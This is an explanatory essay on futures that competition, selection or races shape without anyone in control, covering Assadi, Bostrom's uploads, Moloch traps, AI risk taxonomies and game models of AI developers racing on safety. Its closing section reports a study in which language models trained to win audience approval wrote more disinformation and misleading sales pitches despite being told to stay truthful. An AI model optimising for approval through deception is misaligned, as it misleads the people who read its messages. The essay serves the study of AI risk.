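# Competition, selection and races as futures in which nobody is in control

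## Three answers to who steers the long-run future

Writers on the far future, and on advanced artificial intelligence in particular, often sort the possibilities by who ends up in control. One familiar answer is that people do. They may share control widely, or a few of them, such as the rulers of one state or the owners of one company, may hold nearly all of it. Another familiar answer is that AI systems do, after acquiring goals of their own and enough power that people can no longer stop them. A third answer, which gets less attention, is that nobody does. Competition, selection or a race between rivals determines how the world develops, and no party can change its direction.

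In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an evolutionary future, one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He finds that few writers consider this possibility, and that most of those who look at alternatives to a future humanity chooses have extinction or an AI takeover in mind. An evolutionary future could come about even if people survived and every AI system faithfully carried out its owner's instructions.

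### Causing an outcome and controlling it

Control is the ability of a person, group or AI system to bring about the long-run direction it prefers, and to change that direction if its preference changes. Someone can help cause an outcome without controlling it. In a crowded restaurant, each table talks louder to be heard over the others, until everyone is shouting. The diners cause almost all of the noise, but no diner can reduce it, because anyone who lowers her voice just becomes inaudible to her friends. A diner who likes a loud room gets what she wants only by luck, since she couldn't make the room quieter if she developed a headache. The owner makes hardly any noise but could quieten the room by ringing a bell.

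Control by nobody is a condition in which a process sets the direction and no party can redirect it, alone or through any coordination open to it. For example, if the diners in a loud restaurant could agree by a show of hands to whisper, they would jointly control the noise, even if they never held the vote. Nobody controls the noise if the restaurant has no owner and the diners have no way to bring about quiet. This is easy to confuse with diffuse control, in which many parties each have a little influence and the outcome follows what they jointly want. If the same diners vote on the music, nobody decides alone, but the playlist changes when the tastes of the room change.

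Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D make a related distinction in *The Choice Transition* (2024). They define "deliberate steering" as effort on behalf of large-scale preferences, farsighted enough to anticipate how future forces will interact. Physics gave rise to life, and biological evolution gave rise to culture, without any foresight. They place humanity today between blind processes and deliberate steering, because people have some foresight about their path but cannot coordinate well enough to choose it fully. If that is right, control comes in degrees, and the question about the far future is partly how much control anybody will have.

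### Four terms

The noisy restaurant is an instance of a *collective action problem*: each party does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off than if all had held back. Overfishing and much of international politics have the same structure. Assadi points out that one could trace nearly every risk of human extinction to a problem of this kind. States fail to give up nuclear weapons together, and each country is tempted to let others pay for asteroid protection because it benefits whether or not it contributes. So a collective action problem isn't enough to show that nobody is in control. Parties that can turn to a treaty, a court or a common ruler may still solve it.

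*Selection* is change in a population because some heritable traits survive or spread more than others. It requires variation, inheritance and unequal success, but nobody has to intend the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. According to a 1953 study he cites, Hutterite women had nine children on average, and the sect grew as a result. A Hutterite couple can want a large family without having any view about what share of the next century's population should be Hutterite.

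A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says that this power can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. Discussions of AI often describe the same contrast as one between a *unipolar* world, which has one superpower, and a *multipolar* world, which has several. Several powers that can make and keep agreements may steer well together, so a multipolar world is not necessarily one that nobody controls.

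### From Bostrom to Ord

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which had circulated in draft since 2001, sets out the worry at length. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution will go on leading somewhere good because it has so far produced ever more complex, conscious and capable beings. He replies that past progress may have been luck. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, observers would still find themselves on a planet where it had survived, so the record on Earth gives them little evidence about the odds. He spends most of the paper on a second point, that even if progress so far had been close to inevitable, it would not be guaranteed to continue.

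He develops it through two scenarios. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", people have learned to copy human minds into computers, and these "uploads" begin to hire out parts of their own thinking to specialist modules that do it better. They start with arithmetic, then hand over language and the management of their personal lives. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and over time rivals displace them. The result could be a society richer and more intricate than any today, but with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, play and art disappear because they no longer help anyone to compete. In both scenarios, each upload makes choices that look sensible from its own position, and consciousness or fun disappears without anyone intending it.

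Bostrom argues that present experience is a poor guide to whether this could happen, because humans are far from evolutionary equilibrium. Few men donate as much sperm as they can, for example, although that would be a very effective way to leave descendants. Human reproduction is also slow, which has allowed economies to grow faster than populations and incomes to rise. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population could double in days or less. No economy could keep pace, and average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving little to spend on anything that does not earn income.

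Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their pastimes "eudaemonic". He argues that if only some agents choose to live that way, the others will out-compete them. Laws against creating dangerous variants would come too late, since some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage. Markets would not reliably help either. A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution makes no difference, so each spends the money on something else. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise human-like minds. But unless those policies also maximised its output, it would lose ground to governments without them, and selection would then operate among governments. Some governments might foresee this and drop their eudaemonic policies before any rival overtook them. Bostrom concludes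 that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors and so selection could not penalise its choices.

Bostrom says he is not predicting either scenario, and that there is no strong reason to think such courses are the default or that they are not. His argument shows what would follow if fitness and value diverged. He assumes that less efficient agents lose, but gives a reason to doubt it. Unlike plants and animals, intelligent agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently and verifiably. Some eudaemonic agents could then end up on the winning side of a conflict with their security guaranteed. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful detour to a singleton, since the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton. He also concedes that a singleton might raise other risks, including a permanent, global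 oppressive regime.

His idea of a singleton is also broad. It covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own stability and enforcement. The moral code is an awkward case because, if everyone came to regret it but its provisions kept them from changing it, the world would have a singleton with nobody in control.

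Ten years later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) broadened the worry in *Meditations on Moloch*. He used "Moloch" as a name for the multipolar trap, in which each party does best by giving up something they all value, so all end up worse off. Such a trap doesn't require births, deaths or inheritance, so it can catch firms and states that stay the same throughout.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, as the EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry explains. Some inhabitants want the dystopia if it is enforced, most do if it is desired, and none do if it is undesired. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*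 is the standard example of an enforced dystopia. A desired dystopia lacks nearly everything of value, even though most of its inhabitants want it.

The EA Forum entry uses a thought experiment of Alexander's to show how a world nobody wants could last. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys them for fear of the others. This order is brutally enforced, yet it counts as undesired because no one favours it, including the enforcers. Whether it is also controlled by nobody depends on whether the citizens have a way to agree to stop, and their all wanting to stop doesn't mean they have one.

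### Where classifications of AI risk put such outcomes

Several researchers have tried to list the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and most have needed a category for disasters without a culprit. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) arrange several dozen scenarios in a table by the power of the AI and the kind of agency behind the disaster. The levels of power range from the narrow systems of the time to a mature AI that has taken over the Earth. The kinds of agency are human error, malice or risk-taking, an AI's own faults or aims, the interaction of many agents, and no agency at all. They sort by agency because it indicates whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Measures that affect all of society may resolve arms races and similar traps, they write,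 but regulating any one agent would not.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a scenario in which an economy of automated companies could carry on, without purpose, after people had gone. Alexander had earlier coined the term "ascended economy" for this, as Andrew Critch records in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In their text, Turchin and Denkenberger call it a distributed and "non-agential" superintelligence created by market forces, but in their table they list it under "many agents". They use the table's "no agency" columns for other cases, such as an AI that only answers questions, or a disaster that happens because there was no AI to prevent it. The difference matters because, if many agents produce the outcome, one can at least ask whether they could jointly have produced another.

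In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classify AI risks by accountability: whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. They criticize Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy, which classified dangers by their timing and source, for presuming that an AI system's creators share one intention. That may be false when many systems with different purposes interact. Five of their six types refer to the creators' intentions. The other, "Diffusion of responsibility", covers automated processes that cause harm "even when no one in particular is primarily responsible" for creating or deploying them. Critch and Russell include it partly in case the other five miss something.

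In one of their fictional examples, an algorithm predicts whether a person will be arrested within the year, and employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who share traits with past convicts lose out on jobs, and more of them turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm, suspect the unemployed and arrest more of them, and those arrests feed into the next round of predictions. Courts and regulators try to ban the tool and fail. They also cite a real case, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars of US stock market value within minutes.

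Responsibility depends mostly on what parties have done, whereas control depends on what they can still change. No one in particular was responsible for the flash crash, but people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, so it was not a case in which nobody had control. Conversely, a company that releases a program it cannot recall is responsible for what follows but has no control over it.

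Yampolskiy, Turchin and Denkenberger, and Critch and Russell all sort outcomes by some kind of cause. Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them. Bostrom's contrast between a world with a singleton and a world without one comes closest to sorting outcomes by who holds control, but the moral code shows that counting the powers at the top is not quite the same as asking whether anyone can change course.

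These schemes can classify the mindless outsourcers very differently. A scheme based on cause puts them with the interactions of many agents. The EA Forum entry, which sorts by preference, lists them under *desired* dystopias, even though Bostrom presents the outcome as one that people today would abhor. The entry and Bostrom can both be right, because selection also changes which agents are there to be asked, and those that remain at the end may insist that all is well. One could say that nobody had control, or that the uploads had it all along and exercised it a little at a time, with every module they bought.

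The first question is whether control by nobody is a coherent category, or whether every supposed example actually has a winner or a group that could have coordinated but did not. The second is whether, when selection sets the direction, control belongs to nobody or to the many whose choices determine what gets selected.

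## Futures that almost no one would have chosen

A future is evolutionary in Assadi's sense only if competition leaves the world persistently and significantly different from how it would have been if the dominant parties had been able to choose its course before the competition started.

The cause has to be competition, since people can also end up in a future they never wanted because they didn't know what they were doing. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe recalls Langdon Winner's worry that societies invent one technology after another and drift on a "sea of unintended consequences". That could happen even without any rivalry. Assadi accepts that choosing the future would take a great deal of knowledge as well as coordination, and he leaves open whether anyone will ever know enough. The difference competition makes also has to last, so an arms race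 that two states wind down after ten years would not count unless it left the world on a different course.

A future counts as chosen if the dominant parties would have chosen it, even if most people would not have. If two empires divided the world between them and were both content, that would be a chosen future, however much their subjects hated it. The choice must also be one the dominant parties would have made beforehand. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview about the paper, Assadi says he expects the inhabitants of almost any future to find it reasonable, because many arrangements work better when the people in them like them. Office staff who have come to love overtime will vote to keep it, but you can't infer from their vote what the founders would have wanted.

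The definition doesn't require the future to be bad. Assadi allows that farming might have been a better life than foraging, in which case people would have chosen it, though nobody did. He cares most about whether anybody could actually have made the choice. But under the written definition, a future is not evolutionary if competition happens to take the world exactly where the dominant parties wanted it to go, even if nobody had any control over it. Those parties would be like the diner who happens to like a noisy restaurant.

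### Compromises, elections and extinction

One powerful bloc might want to use the solar system for cities and another might want to keep it as a wilderness, so they agree to take half each. Neither gets the future it would have picked. Assadi still counts the result as chosen, because it lies within the parties' *bargaining range*, the set of outcomes that all of them would accept rather than have no deal. Otherwise, almost any negotiated future would count as one that nobody chose.

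Assadi also leaves out competition that somebody has set up for a purpose. A society may want businesses to compete for customers and politicians to compete for votes, because it expects cheaper goods or better governments. He asks whether someone set up the competition deliberately or whether it emerged from uncoordinated actions with no coherent purpose. That question concerns only how the competition began, and whoever set it up controls it only while they can still change its rules. A parliament might open a market on purpose and find thirty years later that it can't change the rules, because any firm it burdens will move abroad.

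Assadi defines the chance of an evolutionary future as the chance that uncontrolled competition continues if humanity avoids extinction in the near term. Without this condition, the definition could look too broad even with the earlier exclusions, since most extinction risks involve a collective action problem. He also sets aside a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI systems. A race between companies may cause such a takeover, but the AI systems would then be in control.

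### The rise of agriculture

Assadi's main historical example is the change from hunting and gathering to farming. Farming yields more food from the same land, so farming communities could support larger populations, which also grew faster. As they grew, they fought with foragers over land and tended to win. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone in the world lived by farming.

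A band that disliked farming could refuse to do it, but it couldn't stop neighbours who farmed from becoming more numerous. To keep the world as it was, bands across whole continents would have had to agree not to farm and enforce the agreement, and Stone Age people had no means of doing either. They might well have wanted to, because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi adds slavery and a life further from nature to the drawbacks. Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

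The evidence is better for some parts of this story than for others. Assadi cites a 1991 genetic study of Europe by Robert Sokal and colleagues for the spread of farming through territorial competition, and he calls his account "at least a plausible interpretation" of such results. He adds that some people think newer work on ancient DNA supports it. If farmers' genes spread along with their crops, then farmers moved and multiplied rather than only passing on a technique. But migration doesn't show how often they fought, or how many foragers chose to take up farming. On health, he cites work by Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert. Dafoe, too, thinks that the median person's health and welfare probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

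The claim about choice has the least support. As Assadi says, nobody left a written account of not wanting to become a farmer. Bones can show hunger and disease, but not whether parents would have accepted both for a larger family or a store of grain. So the case is good evidence that a way of life can become dominant worldwide without anybody deciding that it should, but weaker evidence that people would have decided against it.

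### When competition narrows choice

Dafoe offered a general explanation of such changes in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology has a large influence of its own on how societies develop. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject it. When they study how a new machine came about, they find people with interests and ideas making decisions, and no sign that the technology determined those decisions. Dafoe thinks they may be right about events seen close up, but that determinism may still hold over centuries. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares the dispute to one about how water moves. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples, but the tides follow the Moon, and someone who noticed this would be right even before anyone could explain it.

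Dafoe attributes the long-run pattern to military and economic competition. Opponents of determinism have said that technology merely opens a door, and he replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

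Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the skill. This lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return in a year with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government that set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe takes a milder example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain's local power stations suited its taste for local democracy, but they became too expensive in wartime, and the country moved to a national grid.

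Competition can have this effect even without a war, because people anticipate one. A government can modernize its army before anyone attacks, just as an aircraft designer can test a wing in a wind tunnel before a plane crashes. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up technology adoption because they want to avoid attack or coercion.

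How much choice a society still has depends on how large an advantage the technology gives and on whether rivals can reach it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggests that Japan held out for so long because it was an island, and that a people on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. He also doubts that fear of invasion shapes housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about a rival can still persuade a country to reform.

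The Japanese case shows that one country lost control of its future, but not that nobody had control, because the United States sent Perry deliberately to open Japan to trade. To show that nobody was in control, one would have to show that another country would have made the same demand if the United States had not. Dafoe's mechanism makes that likely, since other industrial powers had similar advantages, but this case alone can't prove it.

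### Why so many uncompetitive practices survive

People often act in ways that strong competition would be expected to prevent. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make them richer. Many people have no children simply because they don't want any. Assadi accepts such cases as evidence that people today have a good deal of choice. He adds that some constitutions and religions have shaped societies for centuries without obviously giving them a competitive advantage.

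He doubts that this freedom will last. Most people now live well above subsistence, so they can be wrong and still survive. Assadi tells Hear This Idea that a subsistence fisherman with mistaken beliefs about where the fish are will not last long, whereas Assadi's own opinion about a rebellion in Russia has very little to do with his evolutionary fitness. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present period a "dreamtime" for this reason. According to The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson thinks today's wealth, peace and shared culture may be temporary, and that fragmented colonies in space are likely to follow.

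Assadi thinks growth could end because the laws of nature are fixed. Most kinds of task probably have a best method, and the closer technology comes to it, the less there is left to improve. If populations kept growing after that, income per person would fall. A practice that gives an advantage at one level of technology may also not have time to displace its rivals before the next level arrives, but it would have time if technology settled down.

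These arguments depend on things that may not happen. The end of growth wouldn't bring back subsistence if people kept having few children, and a paper Assadi recommends disputes that high-fertility groups such as the Amish must eventually drive the population up. Digital minds would be a more serious problem, because a few people could copy them without anyone else's agreement. Assadi admits that earlier forecasters of overpopulation, such as Paul Ehrlich, were badly wrong, though they were predicting imminent disaster and he is not. Uncompetitive practices have survived, which shows that competition can be weak for a century or two, but he is considering a much longer future.

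### Two routes to an evolutionary future

Assadi describes two ways competition could determine the long-run future. The first is a stable equilibrium. Farming societies took over most of the world, but the industrial revolution then transformed them because it changed what gave a society an advantage. If technology stopped advancing, there might be no further revolutions, and whichever practices were advantageous then could stay dominant indefinitely.

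Space colonization might lead to a future that almost no one would have chosen. Suppose ships spread out from Earth and each claims what it reaches. Nothing can travel faster than light, so the first to reach a region may gain a lasting advantage there. Some settlers stop to build concert halls, and others put everything into building more ships. The shipbuilders make up more and more of the leading edge and claim a growing share of space. Eventually most of the universe might belong to agents whose main goal is to copy themselves. All the original settlers might have preferred to expand more slowly and make more music, but any who slowed down would have found the next region occupied.

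In the second route, competition changes what the parties value. Suppose that digital minds like Bostrom's uploads do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions, and that competition has made them love work and lose interest in music. Their descendants then form a world government and end the competition. They can now choose any future they like, but they will choose it with the values that competition gave them. Assadi therefore counts this as an evolutionary future too. Nobody was in control while the competition lasted, although the descendants are afterwards.

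### Value erosion

An evolutionary future could turn out well, so fearing it requires a separate argument. Dafoe uses the term *value erosion* for cases where competitive pressure causes a lasting loss of what people value. The EA Forum's *Value erosion* entry, which quotes a 2020 essay of his, describes countries, companies or AI systems that outcompete others and lock in bad values. The idea extends a familiar worry about safety, since a company that cuts corners on safety under pressure because safety slows it down may also give up privacy, or anything else that slows it down.

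The Scientific American opinion piece *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its citizens' pleasures. The other spends less on its citizens and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. The second becomes more powerful, might take over the first, and might eventually decide to dispense with its people.

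Competition can also support what people value. Many car buyers will pay extra for safety, and manufacturers advertise it. Value erosion threatens something people value only when keeping it is a competitive disadvantage.

Assadi argues that competition could be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, meaning that it could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. It could do this without making the world worthless, because the best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one, and it would be strange if the traits that win in competition were always the ones that make the world better. But by that standard a chosen future could also be a catastrophe, since a democratic world might vote for something mediocre. To show that competition is the problem, one has to compare its results with what people would really have chosen. Assadi leaves open how good or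 bad an evolutionary future would be.

### Whether anybody was ever in control

A sceptic may say that a future nobody chose would be no loss, because nobody chose farming either. Hanson comes close to this view. In his post *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he describes humanity "coming together to consciously decide its fate" as a dream that futurists have had all his lifetime. One reader paraphrases the opening of his *Look hard then steer slightly* as advice to work out what future we will get if we don't steer it, because humanity will probably do little steering. But the title's advice to steer slightly would be pointless if nobody could steer at all.

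Assadi agrees that people did not choose much of their past, but he argues that the past may be a poor guide, because for most of history no technology could have let people solve global coordination problems. Advanced AI might change that. Systems able to do almost all human work could make the most important decisions and enforce the laws, and they need not age or die. They might preserve a detailed record of their original values, and it might be possible to reset their goals if they drifted. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of people had decided what goals to give the systems. If he is right, humanity would lose an opportunity that no earlier generation had if it let evolution shape its future.

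People who have only a little control can still lose it, and the sceptic also underestimates how much control people have had. When chlorofluorocarbons were damaging the ozone layer, countries agreed to restrict them, and the agreement worked.

A harder objection to answer is that attempts to stop the competition will probably fail too. Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent an evolutionary future, but he is unsure how much anyone can do to bring one about. He measures the tractability of value erosion by how far its probability would fall if people made the best effort they reasonably could. The belief that decisions rarely change the course of history makes value erosion seem more likely, but it is also a reason to expect less from efforts to prevent it.

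## Traps and races in which every party acts and no party gets what it wants

A competition can be hard to stop even when everyone in it wants it to stop. Suppose the best school in a city takes only children who live nearby. In one family, a second parent goes out to work, and the extra income lets them outbid their neighbours for a house near the school. The neighbours do the same. Prices rise until each family has the house it would have had anyway, but less time with its children. A family that gives up the second job to get that time back loses the house.

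This is one of Alexander's fourteen examples of the multipolar trap. In each, somebody gets ahead by sacrificing something all the parties value, and the others have to make the same sacrifice or fall behind.

Some of these competitions are much fiercer than others. A garment maker who raises wages in a highly competitive market goes bankrupt, and a country that disarms alone may be invaded. Scientific journals are under less pressure. They could require researchers to register their studies in advance, and they could publish dull results as well as exciting ones. The first journal to do so would probably survive, but it would look less interesting than its rivals, so the journals never make an improvement that most of them would welcome.

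Alexander's story about a polluted lake shows how such a trap works, and a reply on the blog Nintil sets out the figures. A thousand fish farms share the lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, they all earn $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he makes $999 while his neighbours make $699. The neighbours notice and switch theirs off too, and soon the lake is polluted again.

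The farmers aren't necessarily stuck. On these figures, if 500 farms run filters and the rest don't, the 500 still earn $200 each. They could sign a pact that lapses as soon as any member quits, so that each would earn $200 by staying and nothing by leaving. The pact gives them a way to clean up the lake, whether or not they use it, but only if members can inspect one another's filters and would really switch off their own when someone quits.

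Alexander mentions several things that keep traps from ruining everything. Resources are abundant for now, in a period Hanson calls a dreamtime. Physical limits also help, since exhausted workers produce less. A coffee plantation has to grow decent coffee to win customers and pay enough to attract workers. People can also coordinate through governments, guilds or social disapproval. Alexander worries that technology will weaken these protections. If the plantation discovers a pesticide that raises its yield but slowly poisons its customers, it can keep selling coffee until they find out.

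A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied in *Moloch* that technology may also help customers find out. *Moloch* added that success in a competition sometimes requires a minimum of several things at once. If voters insist on some substance as well as a good appearance, for example, a candidate can't win by giving up all substance for appearance.

### A game between two developers

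Two companies are developing a powerful AI system. Each can work carefully or race ahead, and each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to one company. The other company faces the same numbers.

| | The rival is careful | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival is careful, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If its rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and nothing by being careful. So each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard example in game theory of a trap between two parties. Promising to be careful doesn't help, even if both companies mean it, because each would still gain by breaking its promise.

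Now suppose that a company that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid companies that cut corners or because a court makes it pay for the damage. A company that expects its rival to be careful now prefers to be careful too, because 3 is more than 2. Mutual care is therefore stable, since neither company has a reason to change if both are careful.

Mutual racing is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and nothing by being careful. Each company's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from care and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so care is better when *p* is more than one half. If racing against a careful rival gave 2.5 instead of 2, the company would need to be more than two-thirds sure. In this version, a believable promise can be enough to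 keep both companies careful, because neither wants to race if the other doesn't.

Both versions look the same to someone who sees two companies racing. In the original version, the companies will keep racing until somebody changes the payoffs or enforces an agreement, while in the other they may only need reassurance to stop. There may also be no trap. If both companies got 3.5 when they both raced, they would be better off racing, and neither would want to stop.

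### How selfish the parties have to be

The blogger at Nintil thinks Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. The blogger suggests that cooperation would be possible if people were only 95 per cent selfish. People cooperate with friends and relatives all the time, and even real prisoners often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

Escaping the original game takes more kindness than that. Suppose each company cares about its rival's payoff 5 per cent as much as its own. If the rival is careful, being careful is then worth 3.15 to the company, and racing is still worth 4. To prefer being careful, it would have to care about its rival at least a third as much as about itself. The fish farmers need almost as much kindness. A filter costs its owner $299 a month after his own $1 benefit and brings $1 to each of 999 other farms, so he would have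 to value his neighbours' dollars at about 30 cents each. The 95 per cent was probably a figure of speech, and people do care this much about their families, but it's a lot to expect of competing companies.

Nintil's argument about repetition is more persuasive. Most people who face a prisoner's dilemma will face the same partner again. Suppose there is an even chance of another round after each round of the original game, and each company stays careful until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that stays careful can expect two rounds at 3 points, or 6 in all. One that races gets 4 now and can expect one more round at 1 point, for a total of 5. Even selfish companies would therefore stay careful, as long as the chance of another round was above one in three.

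Companies that release a new model every few months compete repeatedly, but repetition can't help them avoid a race if they expect one of them to win a prize so large that the contest ends. A company that thinks the next round will be the last has nothing to lose later by racing now.

Nintil also describes how people might get out of a trap without a formal agreement. In Alexander's imaginary society, where everybody must take electric shocks and help to kill anyone who objects, a man could tell his family over dinner that the rules are senseless. They wouldn't kill him, and each of them could then talk to a friend. Companies sometimes escape by merging. Staff at PayPal were working 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com when both firms began to fear that a financial crash would ruin them. In March 2000 the two firms negotiated an equal merger.

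The blogger raises a different doubt about Alexander's sweatshop example, in which an owner would like to pay more but would go bankrupt if he did. Perhaps many owners just don't care much about their workers. If so, they want to pay low wages, and no agreement among them would raise wages. Likewise, an AI company that says competition forces it to hurry may have wanted to hurry anyway. To find out, one would have to know what the company would do if its rivals slowed down.

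### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The game has only two companies and two choices, so it can't show what happens when more rivals join or when they learn about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race among any number of teams, each free to choose any level of safety from 0 to 1.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and every other team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, *e*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as just as bad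 as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability affects the result more, and a team gains less by choosing a lower safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if this level is 1 or more. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, while five teams each choose one fifth and the risk is 80 per cent.

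Both teams have cut the same corners, so each has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had been completely safe. The danger reduces each team's expected payoff from a half to a quarter. Both would like to be safer, but a team that took more care alone would lose too much of its chance of winning.

Knowing more about capabilities can make things worse. Putting *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

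| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. In this model, information about rivals generally makes the race more dangerous, although when enmity is low and skill doesn't matter much, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. The race is always safest if they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. By contrast, information can make a competition safer when it lets customers avoid a harmful product.

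More teams usually mean more danger too, but not always. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and enmity is one half. Going from two teams to five then raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent when *μ* is 1, but lowers it from about 2 per cent to about half a per cent when *μ* is 6. Only weak teams take risks when *μ* is 6, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two.

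Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. Such measures could greatly reduce the risk. For five teams that know nobody's capability, with *μ* at 2, halving enmity from 1 to one half lowers the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model leaves out much that could change the result. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, each chooses its safety only once, and no government can punish the reckless. The model does show that a race between the same teams can be very dangerous or perfectly safe, depending on what they know and how much they mind losing.

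### Language models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this kind of sacrifice in actual AI systems. They trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches for real electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of them chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories, and used a separate language model to check the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

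The trained models usually won more contests than the untrained ones, and they usually wrote more harmful messages. With the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5 per cent of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Across both models and both kinds of training, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

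El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales texts to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or about 56 per cent. That's good evidence that the gains in sales weren't just a quirk of the simulated audience, but it doesn't show that people preferred the texts because they were deceptive.

The models became less honest in the same sales task, but dishonesty seems to have won them few extra customers. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. That is about one extra misleading pitch in every three hundred, far too few to explain a gain of almost six percentage points in its win rate. After the simpler training, Qwen won hardly any more contests than before, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent.

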